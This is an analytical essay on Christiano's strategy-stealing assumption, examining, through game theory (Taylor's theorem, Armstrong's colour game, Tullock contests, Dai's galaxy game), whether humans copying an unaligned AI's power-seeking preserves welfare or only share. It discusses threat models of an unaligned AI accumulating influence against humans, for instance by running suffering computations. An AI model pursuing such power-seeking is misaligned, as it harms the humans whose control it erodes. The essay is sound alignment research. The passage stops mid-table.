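# Does strategy-stealing protect welfare or only relative share?

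## The strategy-stealing argument and what its author assumed about total value

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019. Roughly, the assumption is that whatever an AI with its own goals could do to gain power, a group of people with similar resources and an aligned AI (one that does what they want) could also do. If that's right, people who start with most of the world's resources should end up with most of the influence over the future.

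The strategy-stealing argument's conclusion is about a party's share of the total. Suppose people hold 99 of 100 units of wealth, an unaligned AI holds the other one, and a long competition between them leaves only 50 units in the world. If the people still hold 99%, they have 49.5 units, half of what they started with. They would also have 49.5 units if they had lost half their share while the total stayed at 100. A party that cares how much it has, rather than whether it is ahead, should consider the two losses equally bad, but the strategy-stealing argument addresses only the loss of share. Whether it can also address a fall in the total depends on assumptions that Christiano stated briefly and other writers have disputed.

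As an example, two fleets fish the same lake, and each can fish moderately or hard. If both fish moderately, each lands 50 tonnes a year. If one fishes hard and the other moderately, the first lands 60 tonnes and the second 20. If both fish hard, the stock shrinks and each lands 30.

- The *total* is the amount there is to share: 100 tonnes if both fleets hold back, 60 if both fish hard.
- A party's *share* is the fraction of the total that it holds: 50% for each fleet in both of those cases.
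- An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Hard fishing by both is one, because a fleet that eased off by itself would drop from 30 tonnes to 20.
- In an *efficient outcome*, no change would benefit one party without harming another. Fifty tonnes each is efficient and 30 each isn't.
- *Negative-sum competition* leaves every party worse off than some available alternative, as hard fishing by both fleets does.

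Copying is the right reply to a rival that fishes hard. It raises the copier's catch from 20 tonnes to 30 and restores an even split, but it leaves both fleets with 40% less than they would have caught if both had held back.

### The argument from 99 groups

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. He divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred parties are in the same position, so each should expect to end up with 1% of the influence, and the humans together with 99%. Jessica Taylor had already argued for this conclusion in games whose payoffs always add up to one.

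Christiano's contribution was to spell out what the symmetry requires when one party is an unaligned AI. For any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans must have an analogous strategy that captures "a similar amount of flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it. Flexibility matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, while an AI that wants paperclips can start planning for them at once.

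The word "stealing" comes from game theory. In the comments under the post, Christiano explained that he imagines the aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find a good plan, rather than watching the rival and repeating its moves. Gathering resources is the easiest case, since the aligned AI can do what the unaligned one would do, except that the money goes into a different bank account. Other strategies are harder to copy. Favoring collaborators with the same values helps more when those values are common, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not vice versa. A maneuver under obscure parliamentary rules might advantage one set of values in a way that nobody else can reproduce. Christiano wrote that there is no clean argument for the assumption, and offered it as a plausible default whose failures are worth looking for.

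In the comments under the post, Wei Dai pressed Christiano on the difference between influence and welfare. Christiano had said that he wanted to be able to argue that an alignment scheme would lead to an OK outcome under a strategy-stealing assumption. Dai pointed out that this requires a stronger assumption than the one in the post. Humans must capture similar influence, and the universe and human values must also be such that similar influence leads to an OK outcome. He thought that people, himself included, were switching back and forth between the two assumptions, and suggested giving them separate names.

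People can keep their share of influence and still get a bad outcome, even if nobody destroys anything. Christiano worries that humans are physically fragile, and he considers the extreme remedy of putting people into storage and reviving them after the danger has passed. He thinks this is workable, but adds that most people would be very unhappy with a world that needed it and that it almost certainly won't come to that. People in storage would keep all of their flexible influence. Dai raised the darker possibility that the most effective way for an AI to gain resources may be to run huge numbers of suffering computations. A human group that copied this strategy would keep its share but fill the world with something it regards as terrible.

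Humans can also lose relative share without an equal loss of welfare. Christiano notes that if the AI spends everything on influencing the future and humans spend only a tenth of their resources on it, the AI might end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. That is a large failure of strategy-stealing, but the humans spent the other nine tenths on things they care about, and it would be odd to count all of that spending as a loss.

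(Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, uses the phrase for a property of a single AI system or training procedure, namely that it is no better at pursuing some goals than others.)

### Two premises about the total

Christiano connects shares of influence to outcomes in only a few sentences of the post. He treats the long-run outcome as the product of how much influence each set of preferences has and which outcomes are achievable. He then claims that groups of agents with diverse preferences will eventually approach efficient outcomes, and that present decisions barely change which outcomes are achievable.

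A party with share $s$ of a total $T$ ends up with $sT$. The argument from 99 groups is about $s$. The two premises are meant to ensure that $T$ stays near its maximum whatever the competitors do, so that the parties have only influence to compete for. Otherwise, we can't infer how large $sT$ will be from knowing that $s$ is 99%.

**Efficient outcomes.** Christiano argues for the first premise on the grounds that if an outcome is inefficient, there is some change every agent would prefer. For example, two fleets stuck at 30 tonnes each would both sign a treaty that gave them 50 each. He adds that the premise isn't obvious, "especially in light of bargaining failures". Dai replies that it amounts to saying coordination is easy, at least in the long run, when it could be hard, especially on a cosmic scale. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard, and says his own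 uncertainty ranges from coordination being easy to it being hard.

Dai seems right that the premise needs more support than it gets. A better alternative gives everyone a motive to look for a way to reach it, but the fleets in the example already have that motive and are still in equilibrium at 30 tonnes. They also need a way to check on each other and enforce promises.

Even if coordination were easy, reaching an efficient outcome "eventually" may not preserve total value, because efficiency is relative to the options that remain. If two fleets fish a lake down to a tenth of its stock and then sign a perfect treaty, the outcome is efficient given the fish that are left. This premise therefore protects the total only if the agreement comes before the waste, and Christiano gives no reason to think it will.

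Efficiency is also weaker than it sounds. Take the case where one fleet lands 60 tonnes and the other 20. If the fleets can only choose how hard to fish, this is efficient, because any change would cost the first fleet something, and yet the total is 80 tonnes and could be 100. The outcome stops being efficient only once the fleets can pay each other. Then both can hold back and divide the 100 tonnes 65 to 35, which is better for each of them. The premise therefore assumes parties who can make reliable transfers as well as reliable promises. (Extortion passes the test too, since nothing burns if the victim pays.)

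**A fixed set of possibilities.** Christiano supports the second premise by arguing that what we can achieve in the long run depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can influence yet. He makes two exceptions, extinction and the speed of space colonization. Faster colonization would bring in more resources, but he judges this effect small because our decisions shift colonization by decades, while astronomical events unfold over billions of years.

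The claim about delay is easy to check. Because the universe is expanding, there is a limit to how far anything leaving today could ever get. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives that limit as about 16.6 billion light years for a traveler at the speed of light, in coordinates that expand along with space. The paper treats this distance as a travel budget, and any process that takes time uses up the distance light could have covered meanwhile. One year of waiting therefore costs one light year out of 16.6 billion. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so for short delays the fraction of reachable volume lost is about three times as large:

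$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{3\,\Delta t}{R_{max}}$$

That loss is one part in 5.5 billion for a one-year delay and about one part in 110 million for a fifty-year delay. Losing 1% would take a delay of about 55 million years. In a later discussion, Christiano put the social loss from delay at about a billionth of all value per year. That estimate is a few times higher, but on either figure he is right about timing by a very wide margin.

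The total can shrink through waste as well as delay. The calculation assumes that resources are still usable once someone reaches them. If settlers burn half of what they reach to travel ahead of their rivals, they halve the total even if no one arrives late.

If everyone waits fifty years, almost nothing is lost. But if ownership goes to whoever arrives first, a party that waits fifty years alone could lose a great deal to those who didn't, as in the lake example. The numbers that support Christiano's second premise therefore make his argument depend more on his first. They mean that the parties would have a lot to gain from an agreement not to hurry, and the outcome then depends on whether they reach one.

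Dai suggested that some highly consequential decisions may have to be made early relative to the amount of computation a civilization has used, whatever the date. His example was bargaining with agents in other worlds whom we can reason about but never contact, where the party that thinks further ahead before committing itself may end up in a worse position. In that case, humans would risk a worse outcome if they put those decisions off while using their computation to race an AI for resources. Lukas Finnveden answered that the amount of computation shouldn't matter, only what one learns from it. Working out better cooling for computer hardware is harmless, while working out how distant agents bargain might not be. He suggested that a competing AI could refuse to deal with other worlds at all and later hand over to a naive successor that had learned nothing from the competition. The dispute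 is speculative, but it shows how a party might get every resource it was aiming for and still lose value because of how it got them.

The second premise still has defenders. In a 2026 exchange, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, one participant held that if alignment were almost completely solved, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for people who care chiefly about long-run resources, meaning that only the division of those resources would be at stake. The participant allowed for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. The reply was that large-scale war could destroy or degrade much of what there is to share, and that the mere possibility of such a war is enough to violate the assumption of a fixed total. This is correct about the theorem, but how much it matters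 in practice depends on how likely the war is and who gains from the threat of it, which the participants didn't settle.

### The concessions in the 2019 post

Most of Christiano's post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Nearly all of them concern who ends up with influence.

| Failure | What it puts at risk | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Humans can build smart AI but not aligned AI | Share | The most important failure |
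| 2. Values drift over generations | Share held by today's values | Not a large worry |
| 3. Institutions pursue agendas of their own | Share | A real problem, smaller than AI alignment |
| 4. Humans are fragile and need to survive | Share, and welfare directly | Extreme protection is workable but unpleasant |
| 5. Manipulating a person redirects that person's AI | Share | Possibly a huge liability |
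| 6. Some values are easier to spread by persuasion | Share | More important than fragility, because it starts sooner |
| 7. Bargaining outcomes depend on the parties' values | Total and share | No strong view; possibly a big deal |
| 8. Some agents don't mind risking destruction | Total and share | Probably not a big deal |
| 9. Agents with simple values coordinate more easily | Share | Probably not a big problem |
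| 10. Civilizations inside simulations | Unclear | Strange, with no obvious effect on the argument |
| 11. People care about things besides long-run influence | Share, in exchange for other goods | Mostly small, without confidence |

Finnveden sorted the same list in a comment and also identified the seventh and eighth failures as the cases where the total isn't fixed. He read the eighth more broadly than Christiano had. Some groups want others to have less, and might shrink the total to achieve that. A small group also has less reason to contribute to public goods, such as reducing extinction risk, though it benefits from them as much as anyone. If only the large groups contribute, the small group's share grows. A participant in the 2026 exchange likewise thought only two of Christiano's failures violated the assumption of a fixed total.

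The number of failures that affect total value, two out of eleven, is a poor guide to their importance, because these two can take everything from everyone. Any of the other nine can take most of a group's share but leave the world as rich as before. Christiano is also least certain about these two. He says he has no strong view of how severe value-sensitive bargaining is. He is relatively calm about recklessness because he judges that it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident, so careless actors add little to the danger from malicious ones. He calls this a contingent fact about technology that could change or that he could easily have wrong. When Dai objected that some people do want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

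He concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it were, and then consider the possible failures as separate risks. Twenty-three readers of the post estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough, and they were less convinced. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. They were forum volunteers, so their answers don't represent expert opinion, but they were far from a consensus.

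How good the approximation has to be depends on what it is used for. Christiano wanted a modest target for alignment research, under which an AI design succeeds if the people who use it are at no disadvantage against people who use something less safe. Because this target only compares parties, it leaves out any loss that falls on all of them equally, which someone asking whether the future will go well needs to count. In the 2026 exchange, one participant complained that people often cite the assumption as though it were a theorem, when even the original statement was hesitant. Another thought that people who invoke it mostly do so to ask for specific reasons why it fails in a given situation, and how large the failure is. The latter use is much closer to the post. Christiano also notes at the end of the post that a majority of humans wouldn't be limited to copying, since it could stop a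 minority from doing harm.

### Competing while deliberating

Christiano returned to the subject in a 2021 essay, *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. Deliberation here means thinking, learning and talking about what we want. Competition includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, maneuvering in politics and fighting wars. He fears that competition will derail deliberation because it pushes people to become whatever wins, and they may never get to decide whether they want to be that.

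One remedy is for Alice and Bob, Christiano's two stand-ins, to agree to stop fighting until they have worked out what they want. Christiano says this would be hard, since they would also have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an edge later. As a stopgap, he proposes letting the competition continue while protecting their deliberation from it. Alice and Bob each delegate to an aligned AI that makes money, fights wars and keeps its owner safe. Once they have a clearer sense of what they want, they direct their AI systems to use the accumulated influence accordingly. If the systems are competent enough to protect them from the effects of the competition, its state shouldn't much affect what they conclude.

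The shield protects Alice and Bob and the quality of their thinking, but it doesn't reduce the resources the wars consume, which Alice and Bob will eventually want to use. After decades of careful thought, they could each have half of everything and know exactly what to do with it, but find that there isn't much left. A pause would avoid this, but they would give up whatever growth would have happened in the meantime.

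A commenter on the essay raised almost this point. If attack in space is about as strong as defense, wars might consume the resources of the cosmos unless people pause or reach some other agreement before they leave. Christiano accepted that this was maybe the most likely single reason for having to settle everything in advance. He wasn't very worried, because minds running at computer speed would have a very long time to bargain before anyone left the solar system. He was more concerned about destructive technology that would require strong coordination long before that. He did expect strong global coordination before space colonization, with agreements that would spare slow deliberators "a huge competitive hit", though he also described his best guess as not that likely. As in 2019, he relies on a timely agreement to protect total value, and he offers little argument that it will happen.

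In the same discussion, Christiano and Dai also estimated a different loss, which occurs when parties keep their resources but use them badly because they lock in a bad idea or never think the question through. Christiano guessed that about 10% of all potential value would be lost to mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. Dai put the loss at "easily >50%". Christiano thought competitive pressure might halve the first 10%, because groups with dysfunctional habits of thought tend to lose out to others. On that guess, competition would save about 5% of all potential value, to set against whatever it wastes. Dai suspected that the effect is larger, and that human deliberation may have come this far only because competition kept correcting it. Both men present all of this as guesswork, but it is a reason not to measure every loss against a world without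 competition.

### Waste and disadvantage

In a talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separated two worries that he thinks people too often conflate. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves all participants worse off than some available alternative would. His examples are an arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and the savings, and a race to colonize the universe, where all parties burn resources to go faster but would rather go slower. The second is that strategy-stealing fails, so that good values lose ground to other values even if the competition wastes nothing.

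In an arms race, each side can copy the other and keep the balance of power unchanged while both spend money on weapons. Strategy-stealing can therefore work perfectly in the situation where total value falls most. Carlsmith considers this the easier of the two problems because no one wants the waste and everyone wants to coordinate to prevent it. He hopes that better technology will make commitments more credible, but grants that coordination is difficult in practice.

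Carlsmith illustrates the harder problem with what he calls locust-like values, which favor growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. An AI that wants paperclips needs galaxies to make them from, so it has the same reason as any human to avoid ruining galaxies in a race, and the two could agree not to. By contrast, an AI with locust-like values might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A party that wants to use the galaxy for anything won't copy that, and it has no deal to offer, because such an AI likes burning things. Carlsmith also lists less exotic disadvantages, such as refusing to lie or steal, needing to protect frail biological humans, and taking time to reflect carefully.

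The locust is a problem for Christiano's first premise in particular. He expected efficient outcomes because waste leaves room for changes that every agent would prefer. The locust would not prefer to put out the fire, so a universe on fire can be efficient in the strict sense. Everyone else's share then falls along with the total value, even though bargaining has not failed.

The force of the locust example depends on whether anything like a locust ever gains power. When asked about the example after the talk, Carlsmith conceded that it was "a little cheat-sy", because he had taken the behavior that one hopes coordination will prevent and stipulated that somebody values it for its own sake. The competitors that actually arise might not include a locust. At the end of the talk, he thought that coordination could prevent many of the negative-sum cases, but that the strategy-stealing assumption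 may well be false in important ways that coordination doesn't fix.

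## A theorem about shares in games with a fixed total

The argument from 99 groups relies on a theorem by Jessica Taylor about how much a large coalition can secure against a small one. Christiano uses it to infer shares of influence from shares of resources. The theorem covers only games with a fixed total, but its proof is short enough that we can drop this condition and see what still holds.

### Players, actions and payoffs

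In Taylor's game, each of $n$ players chooses an action from the same list. An unknown fact about the world, $x$, may also affect the result. Player $i$ then receives $s_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the players' actions. Taylor puts three conditions on these payoffs:

- No payoff is ever negative.
- The payoffs always add up to one, whatever $x$ is and whatever the players do. This makes it a *unit-sum game*.
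- The game is symmetric, so a payoff depends on what the players did and not on who they are. If two players swap actions, they swap payoffs, and everyone else's payoff stays the same.

For example, 100 prospectors each choose between a northern and a southern valley, knowing that all the gold is in one of them. Those who choose the valley with the gold divide it equally. If nobody does, all 100 divide it equally. Here $x$ is the location of the gold.

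As a formula, symmetry means that for every reordering $p$ of the players,

$$s_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)=s_{p(i)}\big(x,a_{p^{-1}(1)},\dots,a_{p^{-1}(n)}\big)$$

(Taylor wrote $p$ where this has $p^{-1}$. Ham (2011), in *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games*, points out the same slip in an earlier definition by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. With three or more players, the version without the inverse fails to give player $p(i)$ the action that player $i$ took. Read literally, it would force all payoffs to be equal, so everyone in a unit-sum game would get $1/n$ no matter what they did. Taylor's proof uses the intended meaning, so the slip does no damage.)

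A coalition chooses its actions together, and its policy assigns a probability to each combination of actions its members might take. Taylor's Theorem 2 is about a coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, where $k$ is a whole number greater than one. Given the other players' policies, the coalition has a policy that gets it at least $(k-1)/k$ of the shares in expectation, and this is true for every $x$.

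### Copying a minority of one

Suppose one prospector plays against a coalition of the other 99, so that $k$ is 100. The lone prospector goes north with probability 70% and south with probability 30%. Each of the 99 copies this policy using their own random draw, so they don't need to see which way the lone prospector went.

If the lone prospector now traded places with any member of the coalition, the odds of every outcome would stay the same, so all 100 players have the same expected payoff. These expected payoffs add up to one, so each player's is 1/100 and the coalition's total is 99/100.

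The coalition gets this without knowing where the gold is. If the lone prospector goes north and the gold is there, all 100 go north and get 1% each. If the gold is in the south, nobody finds it and they still get 1% each. But if the 99 had all gone south on a hunch while the gold was in the north, the lone prospector would have taken everything. Taylor was interested in coalitions without good prior beliefs about the world, and copying protects them from this kind of mistake.

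The proof also works for a larger minority. Ten prospectors might have a joint plan, such as tossing a coin to decide which five go north. The other 90 form nine teams of ten, and each team tosses its own coin and follows the same plan. The ten teams are then equivalent, so each has an expected share of a tenth, and the coalition's nine teams together have nine tenths. If the numbers don't divide evenly, the leftover members of the coalition can do anything, since their payoffs can't be negative.

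Members only have to coordinate within their team, which is no more than the minority itself does. Taylor considered this important because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so it would be risky to assume that a large coalition can keep a shared secret. How well a coalition communicates does generally affect what it can achieve. *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) studies symmetric games in which all players but one form a coalition, and distinguishes what the coalition can achieve with full communication from what it can achieve with partial communication. Even a coalition with only partial communication can achieve Taylor's bound.

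Her Theorem 1 shows how much a majority can gain by coordinating in secret. Each player names one of 1,000 numbers, and those who name the most popular number divide the shares. If 51 of 100 players secretly pick a number at random and all name it, each outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it, so the other 49 together expect at most 0.1% of the shares. With a long enough list of numbers, the majority can get as close to 100% as it likes. A minority therefore has no general strategy that secures its proportional share, or even a tenth of it.

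### The same proof without a fixed total

Taylor didn't treat games in which the total can change, but her proof needs only a small adjustment to cover them. Keep symmetry and the ban on negative payoffs, and let $T$ be the sum of all payoffs, which may now depend on what the players do. The coalition again forms $k-1$ copies of the minority. The minority and its copies are $k$ interchangeable groups, so each has the same expected payoff, $g$. Leftover members of the coalition get zero or more, so the $k$ groups can't receive more than the expected total between them:

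$$k\,g \le \mathbb{E}[T]$$

The coalition gets everything except the minority's $g$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T]-g \;\ge\; \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

The coalition still gets at least $(k-1)/k$ of the expected total. But $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is now the expected total when the coalition copies the minority, and the two remaining conditions imply only that it is nonnegative. In Taylor's version the total can't fall, because it is one by definition.

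For example, suppose a hundred farms draw water from the same aquifer and earn 10 units each. A farm that pumps hard earns 5 units more but lowers every farm's income, including its own, by 0.1. One farm pumps hard, and the other 99 can either ignore it or copy it.

| | Nobody pumps hard | One farm pumps hard | The other 99 copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1,000 | 995 | 500 |
| Income of the 99 | 990 | 980.1 | 495 |
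| Share of the 99 | 99% | 98.5% | 99% |

Copying does what the theorem promises and brings the coalition back to 99%. To recover half a percentage point of share, the 99 farms give up almost half of their income. They would do much better to put up with the lone farm, since every member that starts pumping hard gains 5 units and costs the coalition as a whole 9.9. (Without a coalition, all 100 would end up in the last column anyway, just as both fleets on the lake end up fishing hard.)

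The theorem establishes what the coalition can get, not that it should copy. In a unit-sum game a bigger share is always a bigger payoff, but it may not be once the total can change. Tolerance also has a downside if the lone farm can spend its extra income on land and more pumps, because the half point might then grow every year. The coalition would have to weigh its future share against the water, and the theorem doesn't address that tradeoff.

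The total can also fall much further. Suppose hard pumping lowers every income by 0.15 instead of 0.1, and incomes can't go below zero. If all 100 farms pump hard, they all earn nothing, so the coalition is still guaranteed 99% of the total but receives zero.

We could restore the unit sum by dividing every payoff by the total, as long as the total isn't zero. Taylor's theorem would then apply to the aquifer unchanged. But the payoffs would now be shares, so a year with 1,000 units of income would look the same as a year with 500 split in the same proportions. Whether the total is really fixed depends on how aquifers respond to pumping, or on what a war does to the things people are fighting over, so copying a strategy can't make it fixed.

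Subtracting the opponent's payoff from each player's own turns any symmetric two-player game into a zero-sum game. This fixes the total, as dividing payoffs into shares does. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) uses this method to analyze a simple rule for repeated two-player games: copy the opponent's last action if it earned more than yours. The idea came from an experiment in which people easily beat every computer program except the one that imitated them. The paper shows that in many symmetric two-player games, including arms races and the use of common resources, even an opponent with perfect foresight can get ahead of an imitator by only a limited amount, however long they play.

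One of the paper's examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. If both swerve, they get 3 points each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0. An opponent who wants to beat the imitator by as much as possible goes straight in the first round and wins 4 to 1. The imitator then copies the move, and both go straight in every later round. After 100 rounds the score is still 4 to 1, when it could have been 300 to 300. Measured by relative payoffs, this is a very good result for the imitator, because it lost by only 3 points.

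An opponent who cares about its own score would instead swerve every time, which Duersch and colleagues note is its best plan against the imitator. Both players then get 3 points per round. So whether the imitator's rule preserves or destroys the total depends on the opponent.

### A majority that loses

Even when the total is fixed, a coalition can't always get a share in proportion to its size. It can't always beat a smaller coalition either, even though some of its members could do exactly what the smaller coalition does. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, found a game in which the larger coalition fails to do so. He used a simple version that a commenter had suggested.

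Five players each choose red or blue. Those who choose the more popular colour pay one dollar each, and those who choose the less popular colour split the money equally. (If all five choose the same colour, no money changes hands.) A coalition of two sends one player to each colour. The other three can see this before they move, but they have only two kinds of reply:

- All three choose the same colour, say blue. Four players have now chosen blue and pay a dollar each to the single red player. The coalition of three loses $3.
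- Two choose blue and one chooses red. The three blue players pay $3 to the two red players, who get $1.50 each. The coalition of three pays $2 and receives $1.50, so it loses 50 cents.

The three players lose either way. Adding one to every payoff and dividing by five turns this into one of Taylor's games. Payoffs are then never negative and always add up to one, and the players with the less popular colour divide a prize of one equally. In the better of the coalition's two replies, one of the three players is among the two winners, so a coalition with 60% of the players gets 50% of the prize.

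Taylor's theorem guarantees exactly that much, one half, because 60 percent is more than 1/2 but less than 2/3, which makes two the largest $k$ that applies. Two of the three players can copy the opposing pair, but the third is left over and gets nothing.

Armstrong showed that versions of this game with more colours make Taylor's bound exact for minorities of other sizes. With 100 players and 34 colours, for example, a minority of 34 can send one player to each colour. The least popular colour can have at most two players, because three in each would require 102. Every winning colour therefore has one player from the minority and at most one from the majority, so the majority, with 66% of the players, gets at most half of the prize.

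| Size of the coalition, out of 100 | Size of the minority | Largest $k$ that applies | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 85 | 15 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 67 | 33 | 3 | 66.7% |
| 66 | 34 | 2 | 50% |
| 51 | 49 | 2 | 50% |

The guarantee falls in steps. When one player leaves a coalition of 67, the guarantee drops by almost 17 percentage points, which is about the worst case. Against a minority of 10% or less, the gap between the coalition's size and its guarantee is less than one point. Christiano's example of 99 against one has no gap. Armstrong's result is therefore an exception to proportional shares, but a small one for the overwhelming majorities Christiano had in mind.

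The trouble comes from the leftover player, not from being in the majority. With seven players and two colours, a coalition of four beats a coalition of three by sending two players to each colour. However the other three divide, the coalition of four has at least two thirds of the winners.

Armstrong also noticed that the losing coalition of three might not hold together. Two of its members could break away and send one player to each colour, just as the opposing pair does. Each pair would then get half of the prize, and the fifth player would get nothing. The breakaway pair would split the same 50% that the coalition had, but between two people instead of three. Taylor's theorem assumes that coalition members care only about their combined share, which is a strong assumption to make about 99 separate groups of humans.

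### What a coalition has to know in order to copy

Taylor herself raised two practical difficulties. One is that the coalition must know something about its rival's policy before copying it. Watching the rival's moves isn't always enough. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who copies the opponent's last winning move loses every round to an opponent who expects it. Duersch and colleagues prove that their imitator can be exploited without limit only through cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. A player who instead copied the opponent's policy, meaning the probability of playing each move, would break even on average.

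The coalition can do without this knowledge if it faces a single rival and understands the game well enough. John Nash proved that every symmetric game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in which all players follow the same policy. In a unit-sum game with 100 players, this equilibrium gives each an expected 1/100. If 99 of them stick to it, the last one can't gain by deviating, so it gets at most 1/100 in expectation. But the equilibrium policy may depend on $x$. If the prospectors know that the gold is in the north, they should all go north, but if they don't know, they can't work out which valley to choose. The coalition therefore needs knowledge of the world instead of the knowledge of its rival that copying requires. The equilibrium policy also protects the coalition only because the total is fixed. Otherwise, the lone player could ruin the other 99 without gaining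 anything itself.

The other difficulty Taylor raises is that the best way to gain resources usually depends on where you are. A company on the coast can get rich by building a port, but a company in the mountains can't copy that. Taylor answers this by treating an action in the game as a rule for turning one's circumstances into a plan. Building a port then becomes something like "build whatever best connects this place to its customers", which the company in the mountains can also do. She added that it isn't obvious how to extract such a rule from another agent's behavior, and left this as an open problem.

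Some strategies depend on particular people instead of a place. Before the colour game, the same commenter suggested a game in which five people each pick a partner, and anyone who isn't in a mutual pair pays a dollar to everyone else. Any two players can come out ahead of the other three by picking each other. Armstrong objected that this game isn't symmetric in Taylor's sense, since "pick Alice" means the same thing whoever does it. If Alice and Bob pick each other, a third player who copies Bob by picking Alice doesn't become her partner. So a latecomer can't steal an alliance with someone who can have only one ally.

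The original strategy-stealing argument comes from board games, and it doesn't require knowing a rival's policy because the stolen strategy is hypothetical. In Hex, two players take turns coloring hexagons on a symmetric board, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Exactly one of them always succeeds. Nash showed that the first player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one instead, the first player could color any hexagon, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. The extra hexagon can't hurt, so both players would win, which is impossible.

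This proves that a winning strategy exists but doesn't show what it is. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, asked whether the winning move can be found efficiently once we know there is one. For two broad classes of games to which such arguments apply, they proved that the task is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. In a simpler example, they let one player choose which side to play in any hard game that can't end in a draw. That player has a winning strategy, because one of the two sides must win with best play, but to use it they would have to know which side that is.

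Taylor's proof is more practical because, once the coalition knows its rival's policy, each member can use the proof to decide what to do without solving the game. Both arguments concern games in which nothing the players do can reduce the total payoff. Every game of Hex, for example, ends with one winner and one loser, however badly both play.

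## A contest in which shares hold and resources are wasted

In the 2026 exchange about strategy-stealing, Wei Dai described a game that is as simple as Hex but lets the players waste resources. It is a *contest*, the economists' term for a game in which parties use up resources to win a larger part of a prize. Dai's two players can copy each other perfectly, and each ends up with exactly half of what is left, but they lose a quarter of what they could have had.

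### Two players and a second galaxy

Players A and B each own half of a galaxy. A second galaxy is unclaimed, and they compete for it by burning part of what they own. If A burns $a$ and B burns $b$, A wins a fraction $a/(a+b)$ of the second galaxy and keeps whatever it didn't burn of the first. A's final wealth, measured in galaxies, is

$$U_A = (0.5 - a) + \frac{a}{a+b}$$

(If neither player burns anything, the fraction is undefined, and we can suppose that they split the second galaxy evenly.)

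To find the equilibrium, consider what happens if A burns slightly more. Each extra unit costs A one unit and increases its part of the second galaxy at the rate $b/(a+b)^2$. A should therefore keep going until

$$\frac{b}{(a+b)^2} = 1$$

B's condition is the same with the letters swapped. Both can hold only if $a = b$, which reduces them to $1/(4a) = 1$. So each player burns 0.25, wins half of the second galaxy, and ends with 0.75. If they had both held back, they would have ended with 1.0 each.

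Holding back isn't an equilibrium, because if B burns nothing, A can take the whole second galaxy by burning a tiny part of the first. A then finishes with almost 1.5 galaxies and B with 0.5.

Copying keeps the split equal here, as Taylor's proof implies, but it isn't always the best reply. Solving A's condition for $a$ gives its best reply to any $b$, which is $a = \sqrt{b} - b$. Suppose B burns its entire half. If A copies B, each wins half of the second galaxy and ends with 0.5. If A plays its best reply instead, it burns only 0.21, wins 29% of the second galaxy and ends with 0.59, while B ends with 0.71. A is richer if it doesn't copy, though its share of the remaining wealth falls from 50% to 45%.

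If both players care about their share of the final total, not their wealth, the waste doubles. A maximizes its share by burning everything if its rival does. Each player therefore burns 0.5 and ends with 0.5, the amount it had before the second galaxy was on offer. Their shares are the same as they would have been in peace.

The size of the loss depends on the value of the prize, not on how much the players own. Each player burns a quarter of the prize's value, provided it has that much. If A and B owned 50 galaxies each, a contest over one more would use up only a tiny fraction of their wealth. But if they kept competing for new galaxies, in the long run they would together burn about half the value of everything they won. Dai meant the game to convey an intuition about colonizing space, but others in the exchange doubted that settlers could gain much by burning more resources.

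### How strongly effort affects success

Dai's formula is a special case of a model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to study rent-seeking, such as firms spending money on lobbyists to win a monopoly. In a Tullock contest, player $i$ spends $x_i$ and wins the prize with probability

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^{\,r}}{x_1^{\,r} + \dots + x_n^{\,r}}$$

We can also read $p_i$ as the fraction of a divisible prize that the player gets, as Dai does. The two readings are equivalent for players who care only about their average payoff.

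The power $r$ determines how much effort matters compared with luck. As Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) explain in *Experimental Research on Contests*, a power of 0 makes the result a random draw that effort can't affect, and a power of 1 makes it a simple lottery in which each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. As the power grows, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder always wins and the losers pay their bids too.

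With two equal players and a prize worth $v$, the calculation is the same as before. When both spend $x$, a little more effort raises a player's chance of winning at the rate $r/(4x)$. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

$$v\cdot\frac{r}{4x} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{r\,v}{4}$$

Together the players spend $rv/2$, or a fraction $r/2$ of the prize. With Dai's galaxies, this works out as follows:

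| $r$ | Won by a player who spends twice as much as the rival | Burned by each player in equilibrium | Final wealth of each | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
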